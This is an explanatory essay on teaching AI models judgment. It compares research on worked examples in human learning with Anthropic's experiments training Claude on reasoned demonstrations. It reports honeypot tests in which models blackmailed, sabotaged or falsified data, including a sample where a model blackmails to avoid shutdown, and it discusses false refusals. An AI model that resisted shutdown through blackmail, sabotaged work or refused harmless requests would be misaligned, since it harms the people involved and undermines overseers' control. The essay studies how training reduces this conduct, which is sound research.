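# Teaching AI Models Judgment with Worked Examples: What Research on Human Learning Suggests

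## Rules, rewards and worked examples as ways to teach judgment

A worked example is a problem presented with its full solution and the steps or reasons that lead to it. Teachers of mathematics and physics have long used them, but MIT's *Worked Examples*, a guide for university instructors, also lists uses in law, negotiation and essay writing, where no formula gives the answer. AI developers now build some of their training data in a similar form. They generate thousands of conversations in which an assistant meets an ethically awkward request, responds well and explains why, and they train a language model on them. They hope the model will then handle requests that the examples don't cover.

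Judgment here means choosing well in cases that no instruction covers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with following clear rules. The document is Anthropic's model spec for its Claude models, a written account of how they should behave and why. Rules make behaviour predictable, violations easy to spot, and models harder for users to talk into something bad. But people who write rules fail to anticipate every situation, and a model that follows a rule rigidly can defeat the rule's purpose. Judgment adapts better but is less predictable and harder to check. Askell and colleagues mostly favour judgment but keep a few absolute prohibitions.

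OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, puts more weight on explicit rules. Its Model Spec combines hard rules, defaults that users can override, and short pairs of good and bad responses to hard prompts. Even so, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that no training process can cover every situation in real use. Both companies therefore depend on their models behaving sensibly in cases that training didn't cover.

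### How training changes a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters (internal numbers) so that it assigns a higher probability to the tokens that come next. The resulting model can continue a villain's speech as readily as a doctor's advice, or almost any other text, but it is not yet an assistant.

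Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce those responses word by word. As Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on this stage of training, developers usually leave the user's words out of the calculation, so that the model learns how to respond and not how to ask. Training then minimises a quantity called the loss, which Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, write in this form:

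L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the example response, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is the negative sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

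Every token in the response counts equally toward the loss, whether or not it matters to the decision. In a forty-token response that turns down a request, the refusal might depend on the single word "can't". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.3 and each of the others 0.8, the total loss is about 9.9, and "can't" accounts for 1.2 of it, roughly an eighth. The rest comes from phrasing, politeness and punctuation, and the model can lower its loss by predicting any of these better.

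Tokens given equal weight don't always have equal influence on the model. Those it already predicts with confidence change it very little, and surprising ones change it more. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore overstate the point in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* when they write that filler words and crucial steps produce identical updates. But surprise is a poor measure of importance, because a model can predict an unusual sign-off as poorly as a refusal. Jia and colleagues tried giving most weight to tokens on which the model was neither very confident nor badly wrong. One small mathematics model scored 67% on a standard test after this version of fine-tuning, compared with 40% after ordinary fine-tuning. So the weighting matters a good deal, at least in mathematics. But these weights still depend on the model's confidence and don't identify the words that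 determine the answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a simple version for problems in atmospheric science in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*. The model wrote eight programs for each problem, and a program received a reward of 1 if it computed the correct answer. Ethical cases seldom have an answer that a computer can check, so developers can instead use a reward model, a second model fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses. Lambert describes the reward model as reducing those judgments to one number for the whole response. Developers cannot tell from that number which sentence was responsible for the score, but over many attempts the features that high-scoring responses share become more common.

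Another method, document training, resembles pretraining more than conversation. The developer writes synthetic articles, stories and reports about the intended behaviour, or has a model write them, and trains on them, usually before fine-tuning on conversations. Anthropic uses all of these methods together, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026).

### One request, four kinds of training

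An invented case illustrates the differences. An office assistant built on a language model can operate a company's filing system. At nine in the evening, a user asks it to submit a compliance report due at midnight. The report has to be submitted from the account of Ines, the colleague responsible for it, who is away and not answering messages. The user pastes Ines's login into the chat. A good assistant will not use the login, because submitting the report from her account would indicate that she had approved it, and she has not. It will still try to help with the deadline.

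A developer who prefers rules could write, "Never use one person's login on behalf of another." They can put this rule in the instructions that accompany each conversation, or train the model on documents that state and discuss it. Anyone who reads a transcript can tell whether the model followed the rule.

In training with rewards, the model might produce eight responses to the request. In five it logs in as Ines. In two it refuses and offers nothing else. In one it declines, then drafts a message to Ines's manager asking who can approve the report tonight. A reward model scores the first five 0, the flat refusals 0.4 and the last response 0.9, and training makes responses like the last one more likely. The scores come with no explanation of what was good about that response, so they are equally consistent with learning to seek approval and learning to mention managers.

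A bare demonstration shows the right response without the reasons for it. The assistant in the example might write: "I can't submit this with Ines's login. I've drafted a note to her manager asking who can sign off tonight, and the report is ready to go once someone does." Fine-tuning on this reply makes the model more likely to produce those words after that request.

A reasoned demonstration shows the same action and adds the reasons for it: "If I filed from Ines's account, the regulator would think she had checked these figures, and she hasn't. The company can explain a late report, but a false sign-off is harder to undo and would be in her name. I'll go ahead if you can show me a record that she has authorised you to file for her." This is the model's equivalent of a worked example. Kutasov and colleagues note that the reasons in Anthropic's data are the explanation the user reads, not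 a hidden train of thought.

In the training loss, those reasons are just more tokens to reproduce. If they come before the decision, the model may learn to predict the decision from them, since it predicts each token from the ones before it. But the loss doesn't require this. A model could learn to give reasons as a matter of style and still base its decision on the word "login".

### The twin case

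In another version of this case, Ines filled in the company's delegation form before she left, allowing this user to file this report through her account, and the assistant can read the form in the system. The hour, the deadline, the pasted login and the unanswered messages are the same, but the right answer is now to submit the report. Refusing would make the company miss its deadline and protect nobody.

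The details that stay the same are surface features, which are details of a case that do not determine the right answer. The right answer depends on whether Ines agreed in a way that her employer recognises.

The rule as written gives the wrong answer here. Its author can add an exception for delegated tasks, but that wouldn't settle cases where the form expired yesterday, covers a different report, or is mentioned by the user but never shown. The last situation is common. As OpenAI points out, an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. Rewards could teach the model to treat the two cases differently if both were in the training set and the scorer noticed the form. With the first case alone, rewards push the model towards refusing whenever someone pastes a login. Demonstrations of both cases without explanations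 would show that the answers differ, but the model would have to work out which of the differences between the conversations was responsible.

The reasoned demonstration looks more likely to help a model with the twin case, because its last sentence already names the fact that decides that case. This is the method's main appeal, and it depends on the assumption that a model that has learned to write the reason will also act on it.

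A real set of paired physics problems offers a check on that assumption. For 72 physical mechanisms, Ran and colleagues wrote closely matched versions of each problem, in which one sentence moved the problem outside the range where the usual formula holds. Across 16 configurations of openly available models, accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower on the altered problems. Warning the models that the usual formula did not apply recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points, whereas supplying the right formula closed most of the gap. They also asked one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, whether the formula was valid. Its wrong answers to the altered problems matched the invalid formula's result about as often when it had just called the formula valid (52%) as when it had called it invalid (53%).

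So a model can write out the relevant consideration and then not use it. This weakness is not universal. On a related set of 46 problems, leading models that reasoned at length before answering got 97 to 99% right. In physics, there is also a correct formula to rely on, unlike in the login case.

### Are models like students?

The case for borrowing from research on human learning depends on a proposed correspondence between how people are taught and how models are trained. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a version of it in a post reproduced on the blog Limboy. He observed that a textbook contains exposition, worked problems with solutions, and practice problems for which the student sees at most the final answer. He matched exposition to pretraining, worked problems to supervised fine-tuning, and practice problems to reinforcement learning. One can extend this comparison to rules,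 since telling a student a rule resembles training a model on a spec, particularly through documents that state and explain it.

It is safer to treat Karpathy's claim that these pairs are equivalent as a hypothesis. The materials match, since a fine-tuned model and a student with a worked example both get a complete solution, while a model in reinforcement learning and a student with an exercise both have to find one. But the learners may do entirely different things with the material. A student can skip a line, reread another and stop to ask why a step is there, whereas fine-tuning pushes the model towards every word of the solution.

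A deeper problem is that the usual explanation of why examples help people may not apply to models. According to MIT, beginners who try to solve problems too early use up their limited working memory on unproductive searching and have little left for understanding the method. A model in fine-tuning has no obvious equivalent of that limit. If examples help students by reducing the load on working memory, they may not help models for the same reason, or at all.

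Hu and colleagues draw a similar parallel, between learning by imitating and learning by doing. They call it a heuristic for interpreting a model's outputs and say it doesn't imply shared mental mechanisms. That seems about right. Classroom results can suggest what to try on a model, but only experiments on models can show whether it works.

### How researchers measure the results

Studies of students usually report an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations. The g version includes a small correction for small samples. If students who studied examples average 65 on a test, students who solved problems average 60, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical student who studied examples scores higher than about 69% of those who solved problems. Studies of models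 more often report a percentage, such as the share of runs in which the model did something wrong. Converting between effect sizes and percentages requires more information, so a d of 0.5 in a classroom cannot be directly compared with a fall from 20% to 10% in a model's rate of misbehaviour.

Transfer means applying what one has learned to new cases. It is called near transfer when the new cases closely resemble the studied ones and far transfer when they do not. For a model trained on the login case, a request to use an absent manager's account to approve an expense claim would test near transfer. A test of far transfer might have the model work alone on a stalled software job, with an administrator's password in a file it can open.

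A common way to look for far transfer in models is a honeypot test, a fictional scenario that gives the model a motive and an opportunity to act badly. Kutasov and colleagues use three, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail scenario, the model learns from company emails that an employee is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Testers run such scenarios many times and count how often the model acts badly. A low rate is the strongest evidence of far transfer when the training data looked nothing like the test, because training on close copies of the scenario can also lower the rate.

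### Three positions and three disputes

People who work on teaching AI models judgment agree on more than one would expect from their arguments, and the large developers combine methods. They disagree about which method to rely on most.

One position is that models should learn judgment from demonstrations that include the reasoning. When Anthropic announced its constitution, it argued that models need to understand why their developer wants a certain behaviour if they are to generalise to new situations, and its later experiments on training data suggest the same. Supporters of stated rules and principles answer that a model should learn the general statement directly rather than infer it from cases, and that the public can inspect and contest a written rule. Supporters of practice with rewards hold that copying a good solution, even with its reasons, teaches a model to imitate the appearance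 of good reasoning, and that skill comes from making attempts and finding out which succeed.

They disagree about three things. The most basic is transfer, meaning whether a model trained on cases like the first login request will also get its twin right, or the stalled software job. The second is whether learners have to explain for themselves why each step is right. Psychologists call this self-explanation, and MIT reports that few students do it unprompted. A model that trains on reasoned demonstrations is copying someone else's explanation. The third is how long examples stay useful. Worked examples help beginners most, and students who already know a subject can do worse after studying them, a pattern known as expertise reversal. A current model has read a great deal about passwords, consent and forged signatures before its first demonstration, so it is not obvious whether it should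 count as a beginner.

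## The case for worked examples from research on students

The educational psychologist John Sweller and his colleagues came to think that beginners learn more, and in less time, by studying solved problems than by trying to solve the same problems unaided. They thought the effort of looking for a solution competes with the effort of learning from it. Around 1980, many prominent educators believed that students learn to solve problems by solving a lot of them, which Sweller and his colleagues considered bad advice for beginners. Research on experts had seemed to support the educators' view, since the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon had concluded in 1973, after studying chess players, that skill depends mainly on practice.

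In *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content*, Renkl (2023) argues that students should study examples until they understand the principles behind them, and only then solve problems to refine the skill and make parts of it automatic.

### How searching gets in the way of learning

Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000) reproduce a typical worked example in *Learning from Examples*, a review of the field. A box holds three red balls and two white ones, and someone draws two balls without putting them back. What is the probability of drawing a red ball first and a white one second? In the solution, the first probability is 3/5 because three of the five balls are red. Four balls are then left, two of them white, so the second is 2/4. Multiplying the two gives 6/20, or 3/10.

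A beginner who gets this problem without the solution has to search for one. They have to work out whether to add or multiply the fractions, and whether the second fraction is out of five or out of four. Meanwhile, they have to keep the goal, the numbers and the half-finished attempt in working memory, which holds only the small amount a person can think about at once. According to cognitive load theory, which Sweller developed out of this research, the search fills working memory. The student may arrive at 3/10 and still not know why the method was right, because they had little capacity left to notice.

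The student needed to notice the pattern that links this type of problem to its method. Psychologists call such a pattern, once stored in memory, a schema. Here it would be something like "for two draws in a row, multiply, and work out the second fraction from what is left in the box". Experts have many schemas and use them to recognise the type of problem, whereas beginners often go by surface features. If the person puts the first ball back, for example, the story is nearly the same but the answer becomes 3/5 × 2/5, or 6/25. Renkl observes that overwhelmed students tend to copy the solution of an earlier problem and change the numbers. That sometimes produces the right answer, but it would fail here, for much the same reason that a rule about passwords failed in the second version of the login case.

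A student who is given a worked solution doesn't have to search for one, so they can use all of their working memory to understand the steps, such as why the second fraction has a denominator of four. However, they may not use it that way.

If overload is the problem, badly laid out examples should fail too. Rohani Tarmizi and Sweller tested this with circle geometry in 1988 (Atkinson and colleagues describe the experiment in detail). One group solved six pairs of problems. The other group worked through similar pairs in which the first problem was already solved, and both had the same amount of time. The examples kept the diagram and the explanation apart, so students had to keep matching the two. This time the examples gave no advantage, and the students who had only solved problems were faster on the test afterwards. When the researchers wrote the explanations into the diagram, the examples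 again worked better than solving problems alone. This is strong evidence for Sweller's explanation, because the main change was how much work it took to read the solutions.

### The algebra experiments

Sweller and Cooper reported the founding experiments on worked examples in 1985. They first checked that schemas matter in algebra by comparing Year 9, Year 11 and university mathematics students. The more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different methods.

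The other four experiments tested worked examples as a teaching method. One group of students solved practice problems, while the other repeatedly studied a solved problem and then solved a similar one. Studying an example took considerably less time than solving a problem. Afterwards, the students who had studied examples also solved similar problems faster and made fewer mathematical errors than the comparison group. The fifth experiment controlled for study time. According to the researcher Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper, students in that experiment who had studied examples took about half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors.

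Those are large gains, but they appeared only on problems with the same structure as the ones studied. Modest changes to the problems removed the advantage. Sweller and Cooper interpreted this to mean that a beginner's knowledge of algebra consists of a few narrow schemas, and that general rules may emerge only after a lot of practice on a wider range of problems. So the best-known experiments in favour of worked examples found only near transfer. They don't support the hope that a model trained on login requests will also behave well when it finds an administrator's password during a software job.

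Later results are more mixed. In one classroom study, 12-year-olds who studied geometry examples from a booklet outscored those who worked on problems without examples by 1.28 standard deviations on the kind of problem they had studied and by 0.89 on transfer problems. The results seem to depend largely on how varied the examples are.

Critics have also argued that worked examples look good only because the comparison group had to solve problems without help. Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues addressed this in *The worked-example effect* by using a much stronger comparison, a computer program called a Cognitive Tutor that supports students as they solve problems. They built a second version with worked examples, gradually removing solution steps so that students did more themselves. In their first experiment, students with the examples acquired about as much procedural skill as the others in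 less time, so the main advantage of adding examples to good tutoring may be speed.

### The average effect in mathematics

In *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) screened 8,033 abstracts and kept 55 studies, with 181 effect sizes, covering students from elementary school to university. According to a summary from the University of Delaware, where Barbieri works, the studies compared worked examples with more standard practice, such as solving problems. Worked examples improved performance by an average of g = 0.48, or about half a standard deviation. They helped both when students were first learning a skill and when they were practising it.

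The results vary a lot around the average. Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues (2022) presented an earlier version of the analysis as a poster, using a slightly different set of studies. Its 185 effect sizes ran from −1.80 to 4.66, and 41 were negative. By a standard estimate, about 94% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. A teacher can reasonably expect worked examples to help, but can't count on a gain of half a standard deviation from any particular set.

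Barbieri and colleagues looked for features that might explain the differences. Studies that used only correct examples found larger effects than studies that included any incorrect ones. Prompting students to explain the examples to themselves was associated with smaller effects, which surprised many people in the field. The result on incorrect examples could matter to AI developers, since OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, shows bad responses beside good ones. But the result isn't very secure. It comes from comparing different studies, and the 2022 version also examined the type of example and found no significant difference. The parallel is also awkward, because a teacher who shows students a wrong solution tells them that it is wrong, whereas supervised fine-tuning on a bad response would teach the model to produce it.

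### Subjects without a formula

Deciding whether to use a colleague's login is more like arguing a case than calculating a probability. Renkl calls such material ill-structured, meaning that no procedure guarantees the right answer and learners have to rely on rules of thumb. Researchers have tried worked examples in a range of ill-structured areas, including legal cases, medical diagnosis, literary essays, negotiation and teachers' decisions about managing a classroom.

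Renkl thinks Sweller's explanation applies here too. If a student has only just heard what a two-sided argument consists of and immediately has to construct one about a complex topic, they will be as overwhelmed as the beginner in probability.

But examples in these subjects give students more to understand. The story about balls in a box takes no effort to follow. An example of good arguing needs a topic, such as whether to resettle the lynx in a part of Germany, and a student who can't follow the dispute won't see how one speaker rebuts the other. Renkl calls the lynx the exemplifying domain and the skill of arguing the learning domain. Students who know little about the exemplifying domain learn less of the skill. Tasks that draw their attention to the exemplifying domain also hurt learning. For example, in an experiment on learning to construct geometric proofs, students did worse when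 they had to fill in gaps in the geometric expressions.

Schworm and Renkl (2007) studied this problem in *Learning argumentation skills through the use of prompts for self-explaining examples*. Seventy-one student teachers studied examples of people arguing about stem-cell research and about why girls and boys achieve differently in mathematics and science. The four groups differed in whether they were prompted to explain the examples and in what the prompts were about. The examples taught students about argumentation, such as what a good argument contains, but to get better at arguing, students needed prompts that directed them to the principles of argumentation. Prompts about the topic of the argument hindered the development of this skill.

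So people, too, can know what a good answer involves and fail to produce one, much like the language model that called a physics formula invalid and then used it. The experiment was small, with about 18 people in each group. All the groups studied examples, so it can't show whether examples work better than just practising arguments. In a later experiment with 83 people, a 50-minute lesson built on video examples improved the quality of participants' arguments, and they still knew more about argumentation a week later. But the comparison group had no such lesson, so this experiment can't show whether examples work better than practice either.

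Renkl describes most lessons like these as "kick-off interventions", a good start on skills that take much longer to develop.

### What ethics courses achieve

A course in professional ethics is probably the closest thing in human education to teaching a model judgment. In many evaluations, these courses have had smaller average effects on students' moral reasoning and judgment than worked examples have had in mathematics. Combined results from 26 evaluations of ethics teaching in the sciences show a modest benefit. The more successful courses used cases, had students interact and let them practise making realistic decisions. Results seem worse in business ethics, where *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (2009) found that courses had a minimal impact on students' ethical perceptions, awareness and behaviour.

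Later analyses separated the different things students might learn. Across ethics courses in the sciences, the average effect was 0.78 for knowledge, 0.39 for moral reasoning and only 0.25 for moral judgment. The effect was probably largest for knowledge because students can quickly memorise the answers to a knowledge test, such as which kinds of work count as a contribution to a scientific paper. In a test of moral reasoning, they have to decide which considerations matter most in a dilemma.

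The most informative of these analyses covers 30 studies of training in research integrity. The average gain in judgment was about 0.33, after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. Judgment improved most in courses where students imagined how they themselves would handle a concrete problem, including the pressures and emotions involved. Detached discussion of cases, which many teachers consider the best method, improved judgment less. Having students apply official guidelines improved their knowledge but not their judgment, and covering more cases made no significant difference.

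This is evidence for teaching with cases, but a case in an ethics seminar is often not a worked example. Students typically get the problem and have to work out an answer, perhaps with some feedback. Imagining a response is closer to practice than to studying a finished solution, so these results support practice at least as well as they support worked examples. The successful courses also tended to combine cases with interaction and practice, so it is unclear how much the cases contributed.

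There are also doubts about what the evaluations measure. *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?* (van Loon, Crean and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 162 articles on research-integrity teaching. It found some published evidence that 15 tests of research conduct measure what they are supposed to, and judged the evidence strong for three of them. Study designs are often weak as well. Of the 26 studies reviewed in *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, five described assigning students at random, and eight followed up with students months or years later.

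Evidence on actual conduct is scarcer still. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found two laboratory studies of honesty and two usable sets of data on donations to student charities. Together they suggested that ethics classes had no overall effect, though he thought the research was too limited to support much of a conclusion. Researchers can run honeypot tests on models, but a university has no practical way to find out which of its graduates would falsify data if they were sure of getting away with it.

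### A learner without working memory

Even the strongest classroom results don't automatically apply to models, because Sweller's explanation depends on a limit that a model in training doesn't have. A student has to use the same limited working memory both to solve a problem and to learn from it. A model's parameters are instead adjusted by gradient descent. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. The program computes this adjustment separately, after the model has made its predictions, and a confusing example doesn't use up any capacity that the adjustment needs. In supervised fine-tuning, the model also doesn't search for a solution, because the whole response is already in the example.

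So overload can't be the reason worked examples help models, if they do help. Much of the practical advice based on overload also loses its basis. Developers have no particular reason to keep training examples short, or to choose easy subject matter to free up the model's attention. The geometry experiment with the separated diagrams is among the least useful evidence about models because it is some of the best evidence for Sweller's theory of overload in people.

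Models have a loose equivalent of limited working memory when they answer a question. A standard language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it may handle a hard decision better if it can write out some reasoning first. That could be a reason to put the considerations before the decision in a training example. But this limits what the model can work out in a single step, not how much it can learn from an example.

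The point about wasted search doesn't depend on working memory, so it could well carry over to models. A learner can't learn from a good solution it never finds. If all eight of a model's attempts at the login request use Ines's password, rewards have no better response to reinforce, whereas a demonstration supplies one immediately. This is an argument about efficiency, in line with the time that students saved in the Cognitive Tutor experiment. It applies just as much to demonstrations without reasons, so it doesn't support adding reasons to them.

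The case for including worked examples depends on whether they can direct the learner to the structure of the problem, and there is some evidence that they can for people. Atkinson and colleagues describe a series of experiments by Richard Catrambone, who labeled groups of steps in worked examples according to their purpose. In the first, college students learned a topic in probability from four examples, with or without labels. The two groups did equally well on familiar problems and on most of the new ones, but the students with labels did better on one new problem that required them to adapt the method. Catrambone's later experiments found a more consistent benefit. Oddly, the content of the labels made little difference. He suggests that a label helps by showing that certain steps belong together, which leads the learner to ask why.

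A stated reason in a model's training data might do something similar. "The regulator would think she had checked these figures" connects the refusal to Ines's approval rather than to the late hour or the pasted password. But a student can recognise a label as a clue and decide to think about it, whereas the fine-tuning loss weights all tokens equally. In Renkl's terms, compliance reports are the exemplifying domain and the question of whose consent counts is the learning domain, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them. Schworm and Renkl's student teachers needed prompts to keep their attention on the learning domain. Developers can partly compensate by choosing examples in which the paperwork stays the same but the consent varies, so that a model must use the consent to predict the right response. To find out whether the reasons add anything beyond that, they have to train models with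 and without them and compare the results.

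## The case for training models on demonstrations that give reasons

The main evidence for reasoned demonstrations comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues write that "the reasons matter more than the actions". They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of example responses and counted how often each copy misbehaved in honeypot tests. Copies trained on good behaviour with fuller ethical reasoning misbehaved much less often than copies trained on good behaviour with little explanation.

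The work began as an attempt to fix a problem Anthropic found in 2025, when its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in honeypot tests. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, as Kutasov and colleagues recall in a shorter version of the article. They blame the safety training, which was nearly all ordinary chat, whereas in the tests the model had tools and worked alone. They think the model, with little relevant safety training, treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories often do. Consistent with this explanation, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a test about sabotaging cancer research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

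### Good behaviour with few reasons

The obvious remedy was to train the model on cases like those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They collected the model's own responses and used a second model to remove any in which the assistant took the unethical option. Then they fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens.

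All of those transcripts showed an assistant turning down an opportunity to misbehave much like the ones in the tests, but the average rate of misbehaviour over the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts by their score from Anthropic's reward model worked even less well. The researchers suspect that the reward model scored this kind of situation inaccurately.

The researchers then changed how they generated the responses. They added a few sentences to each scenario's system prompt, the instructions a developer can place before a conversation to tell a model how to behave. The version that worked best told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, speak up against unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers then deleted the added sentences and trained on each original scenario followed by its new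 response.

If the added sentences had not been deleted, Sonnet 4 could have learned to reason this way only when told to. Without them, it can lower its loss only by making such reasoning more likely in response to the scenario alone, so the reasoning it produced on request becomes its default.

The researchers again removed any transcript in which the assistant misbehaved, so both datasets showed the same kind of decision, but the new responses more often discussed the model's values and obligations. Training on the best set reduced the rate of misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The number of examples doesn't explain the gap between 15% and 3%, because the results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

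Two published samples illustrate the contrast. In one, written without the extra sentences, an assistant at a boat-repair business reads emails suggesting that it sabotage a rival system. It discusses the repair job, the rival's safety record and its own goals at length, then refuses in a sentence or two, saying that sabotage would compromise its integrity and create unpredictable risks. In the other, written with the extra sentences, an assistant has the chance to falsify performance data. It lists its obligations, acknowledges that its managers' measure is unfair, and plans to object through the proper channels.

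Even the first set included some reasoning, since the boat-repair assistant gives a short reason. Strictly speaking, the experiment compared demonstrations that had a little ethical reasoning with ones that had a lot.

### Advice about someone else's dilemma

Kutasov and colleagues built a second dataset, called "difficult advice", to see whether training on less similar cases would also work. In this dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant advises. In the login case, the assistant in a honeypot transcript would decide whether to use Ines's password itself, while in an advice transcript it would advise a user who has the password and wants to know whether to use it.

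The researchers built the dataset in six steps:

1. They divided Anthropic's constitution into sections that different prompts could address.
2. Claude generated scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem where a fair amount is at stake, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafted a prompt for each scenario.
4. Claude reviewed the draft and rewrote it, for example to remove users who introduce themselves by name or supply more background than a real person would.
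5. Claude wrote a first response under a temporary system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the responses, because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour in question. Sonnet 4 therefore trained on responses that it could already produce when given the constitution. This suggests that the training changed Sonnet 4's default behaviour more than its knowledge of ethics.

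In a transcript the researchers picked at random, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to disrupt before a human has to approve. The current limit is 10%, and attackers are exploiting the wait for approval. The assistant declines to name a number, because it doesn't know the grid and thinks the decision belongs to the people who run it. It notes that the limit was set after an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and says it would want to know why that happened before giving software more authority. It suggests letting software take small, reversible steps immediately while humans approve anything that could cause a serious outage. It also asks whether faster approval would solve the problem without a higher limit.

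Three million tokens of this material reduced misbehaviour in the honeypot tests about as much as 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts. The model trained on it also did better than the honeypot-trained models on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misconduct. The second result is more impressive because training on honeypots had reduced misbehaviour in the honeypot tests without improving results on the broader assessment.

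To find out which steps mattered, the researchers left some out and trained again. Leaving out step 4, the rewriting of the prompts, gave a misbehaviour rate of 2%, within the margin of error of the full method. Leaving out step 6, the final rewriting of the responses, gave a rate of 19%, close to the 22% of the model with no extra training, so nearly all of the benefit depended on that step.

This dataset differed greatly from the tests in format. The model only gave advice in a chat, whereas in the tests it acted alone with access to company email. The themes were more similar. According to the article's appendix, the researchers began by telling Claude which behaviour worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked it for relevant principles. The power-grid conversation, about how far a machine should act without human approval, relates to the same concern.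 The results are therefore good evidence of transfer to a new format and role, but weaker evidence of transfer to unrelated moral problems.

After training on other people's problems, Sonnet 4 behaved better when it faced a problem itself. Students in research-integrity courses showed the opposite pattern, gaining more from imagining themselves in a problem than from detached discussion.

### What "demonstrations" and "reasoning" mean here

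Kutasov and colleagues say that training on demonstrations of good behaviour is often insufficient. Difficult advice, their best conversation dataset, seems at first to contradict this, because it too consists of demonstrations. The model learns from its example responses by ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

The conflict is mostly about words. The researchers use "demonstrations" to mean examples that show the right action, and they count explanations of why one action is better than another as teaching principles. Their experiments support the view that demonstrations with few or no reasons are a weak way to train judgment, and that demonstrations with reasons are much stronger. The experiments don't support giving up on examples, and the researchers think it works best to combine examples with more direct teaching of principles, which they do partly through documents about the constitution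 and stories about well-behaved AIs.

"Reasoning" here means only the explanation that the user reads. For all these datasets, the researchers switched off extended thinking, the mode in which Claude models write out private working.

If that explanation comes before the action, it may still help the model reason in some of the ways private thought does. Sample responses to the blackmail test are consistent with this. One model that chose blackmail called it an ethical grey area and went ahead because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its goal. After training on difficult advice, a model considered five options, rejected blackmail and spreading gossip, and accepted the shutdown because the company's leaders had approved it. The training may have taught the model better values or taught it to consider its options before acting. Either would be useful, but a habit of considering options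 would help less in tasks where the model acts quickly and explains nothing.

### Better reasons or better responses?

The two sets of honeypot transcripts differed in more than how much reasoning they contained. The temporary prompt specified which values the model should hold, such as openness and deference to human decisions, and these are close to what the tests measure. The prompt may also have changed the length and tone of the responses and what the assistant proposed to do next. The full version of the article makes clear that the researchers generated new responses. The shorter version describes them as rewriting the responses to include deliberation, which might suggest that nothing else changed. The 3% figure comes from the best of several prompts, so it probably overstates the benefit a little.

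The result without the rewriting step raises a more serious doubt. Advice about a dilemma consists largely of reasons, and the model wrote its first drafts under a prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution. Yet training on those drafts left the rate of misbehaviour at 19%, so including reasons was evidently not enough. The rewritten responses may have given better reasons, by picking out the considerations that the constitution treats as decisive, or the rewriting may have improved something else, such as the advice itself. The researchers say the step made the responses "higher quality", which could mean either.

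The researchers also found a way to reduce misbehaviour that didn't depend on adding reasons. They trained the model on well-behaved responses preceded by one of their prompts, which told it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This reduced misbehaviour more than training without the prompt did. Presumably the model learned to behave well even when told to do the opposite.

General polish is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The reward model scores responses as a whole, and selecting the transcripts it scored highly made the results worse. This is weak evidence, given how inaccurate the reward model was on these cases.

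Longer explanations could help partly because they increase the share of the training loss that comes from ethical reasoning. In a transcript that is mostly about propeller damage, few of the tokens that make up the loss concern ethics. When the assistant spends several paragraphs on its obligations, the model has to get better at predicting ethical considerations in order to reduce its loss. If this is right, a model could benefit from fuller reasons without understanding how they support the decision.

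A cleaner experiment would hold the decision, length and general quality constant and vary only the reasons. One version would pair each decision with a well-written explanation from a different case. If a model trained on these pairs did as well as one trained on the matching explanations, the benefit would not depend on the reasons matching the decisions.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the reasons, though it deals with a different problem. It compares three kinds of safety demonstration: a refusal alone, the reasons alone, and both together. It measures false refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Models trained on the reasons alone made fewer false refusals. The same was true when the researchers put two safety demonstrations in the prompt instead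 of fine-tuning the model, and the benefit was greatest when the reasons were specific to the request.

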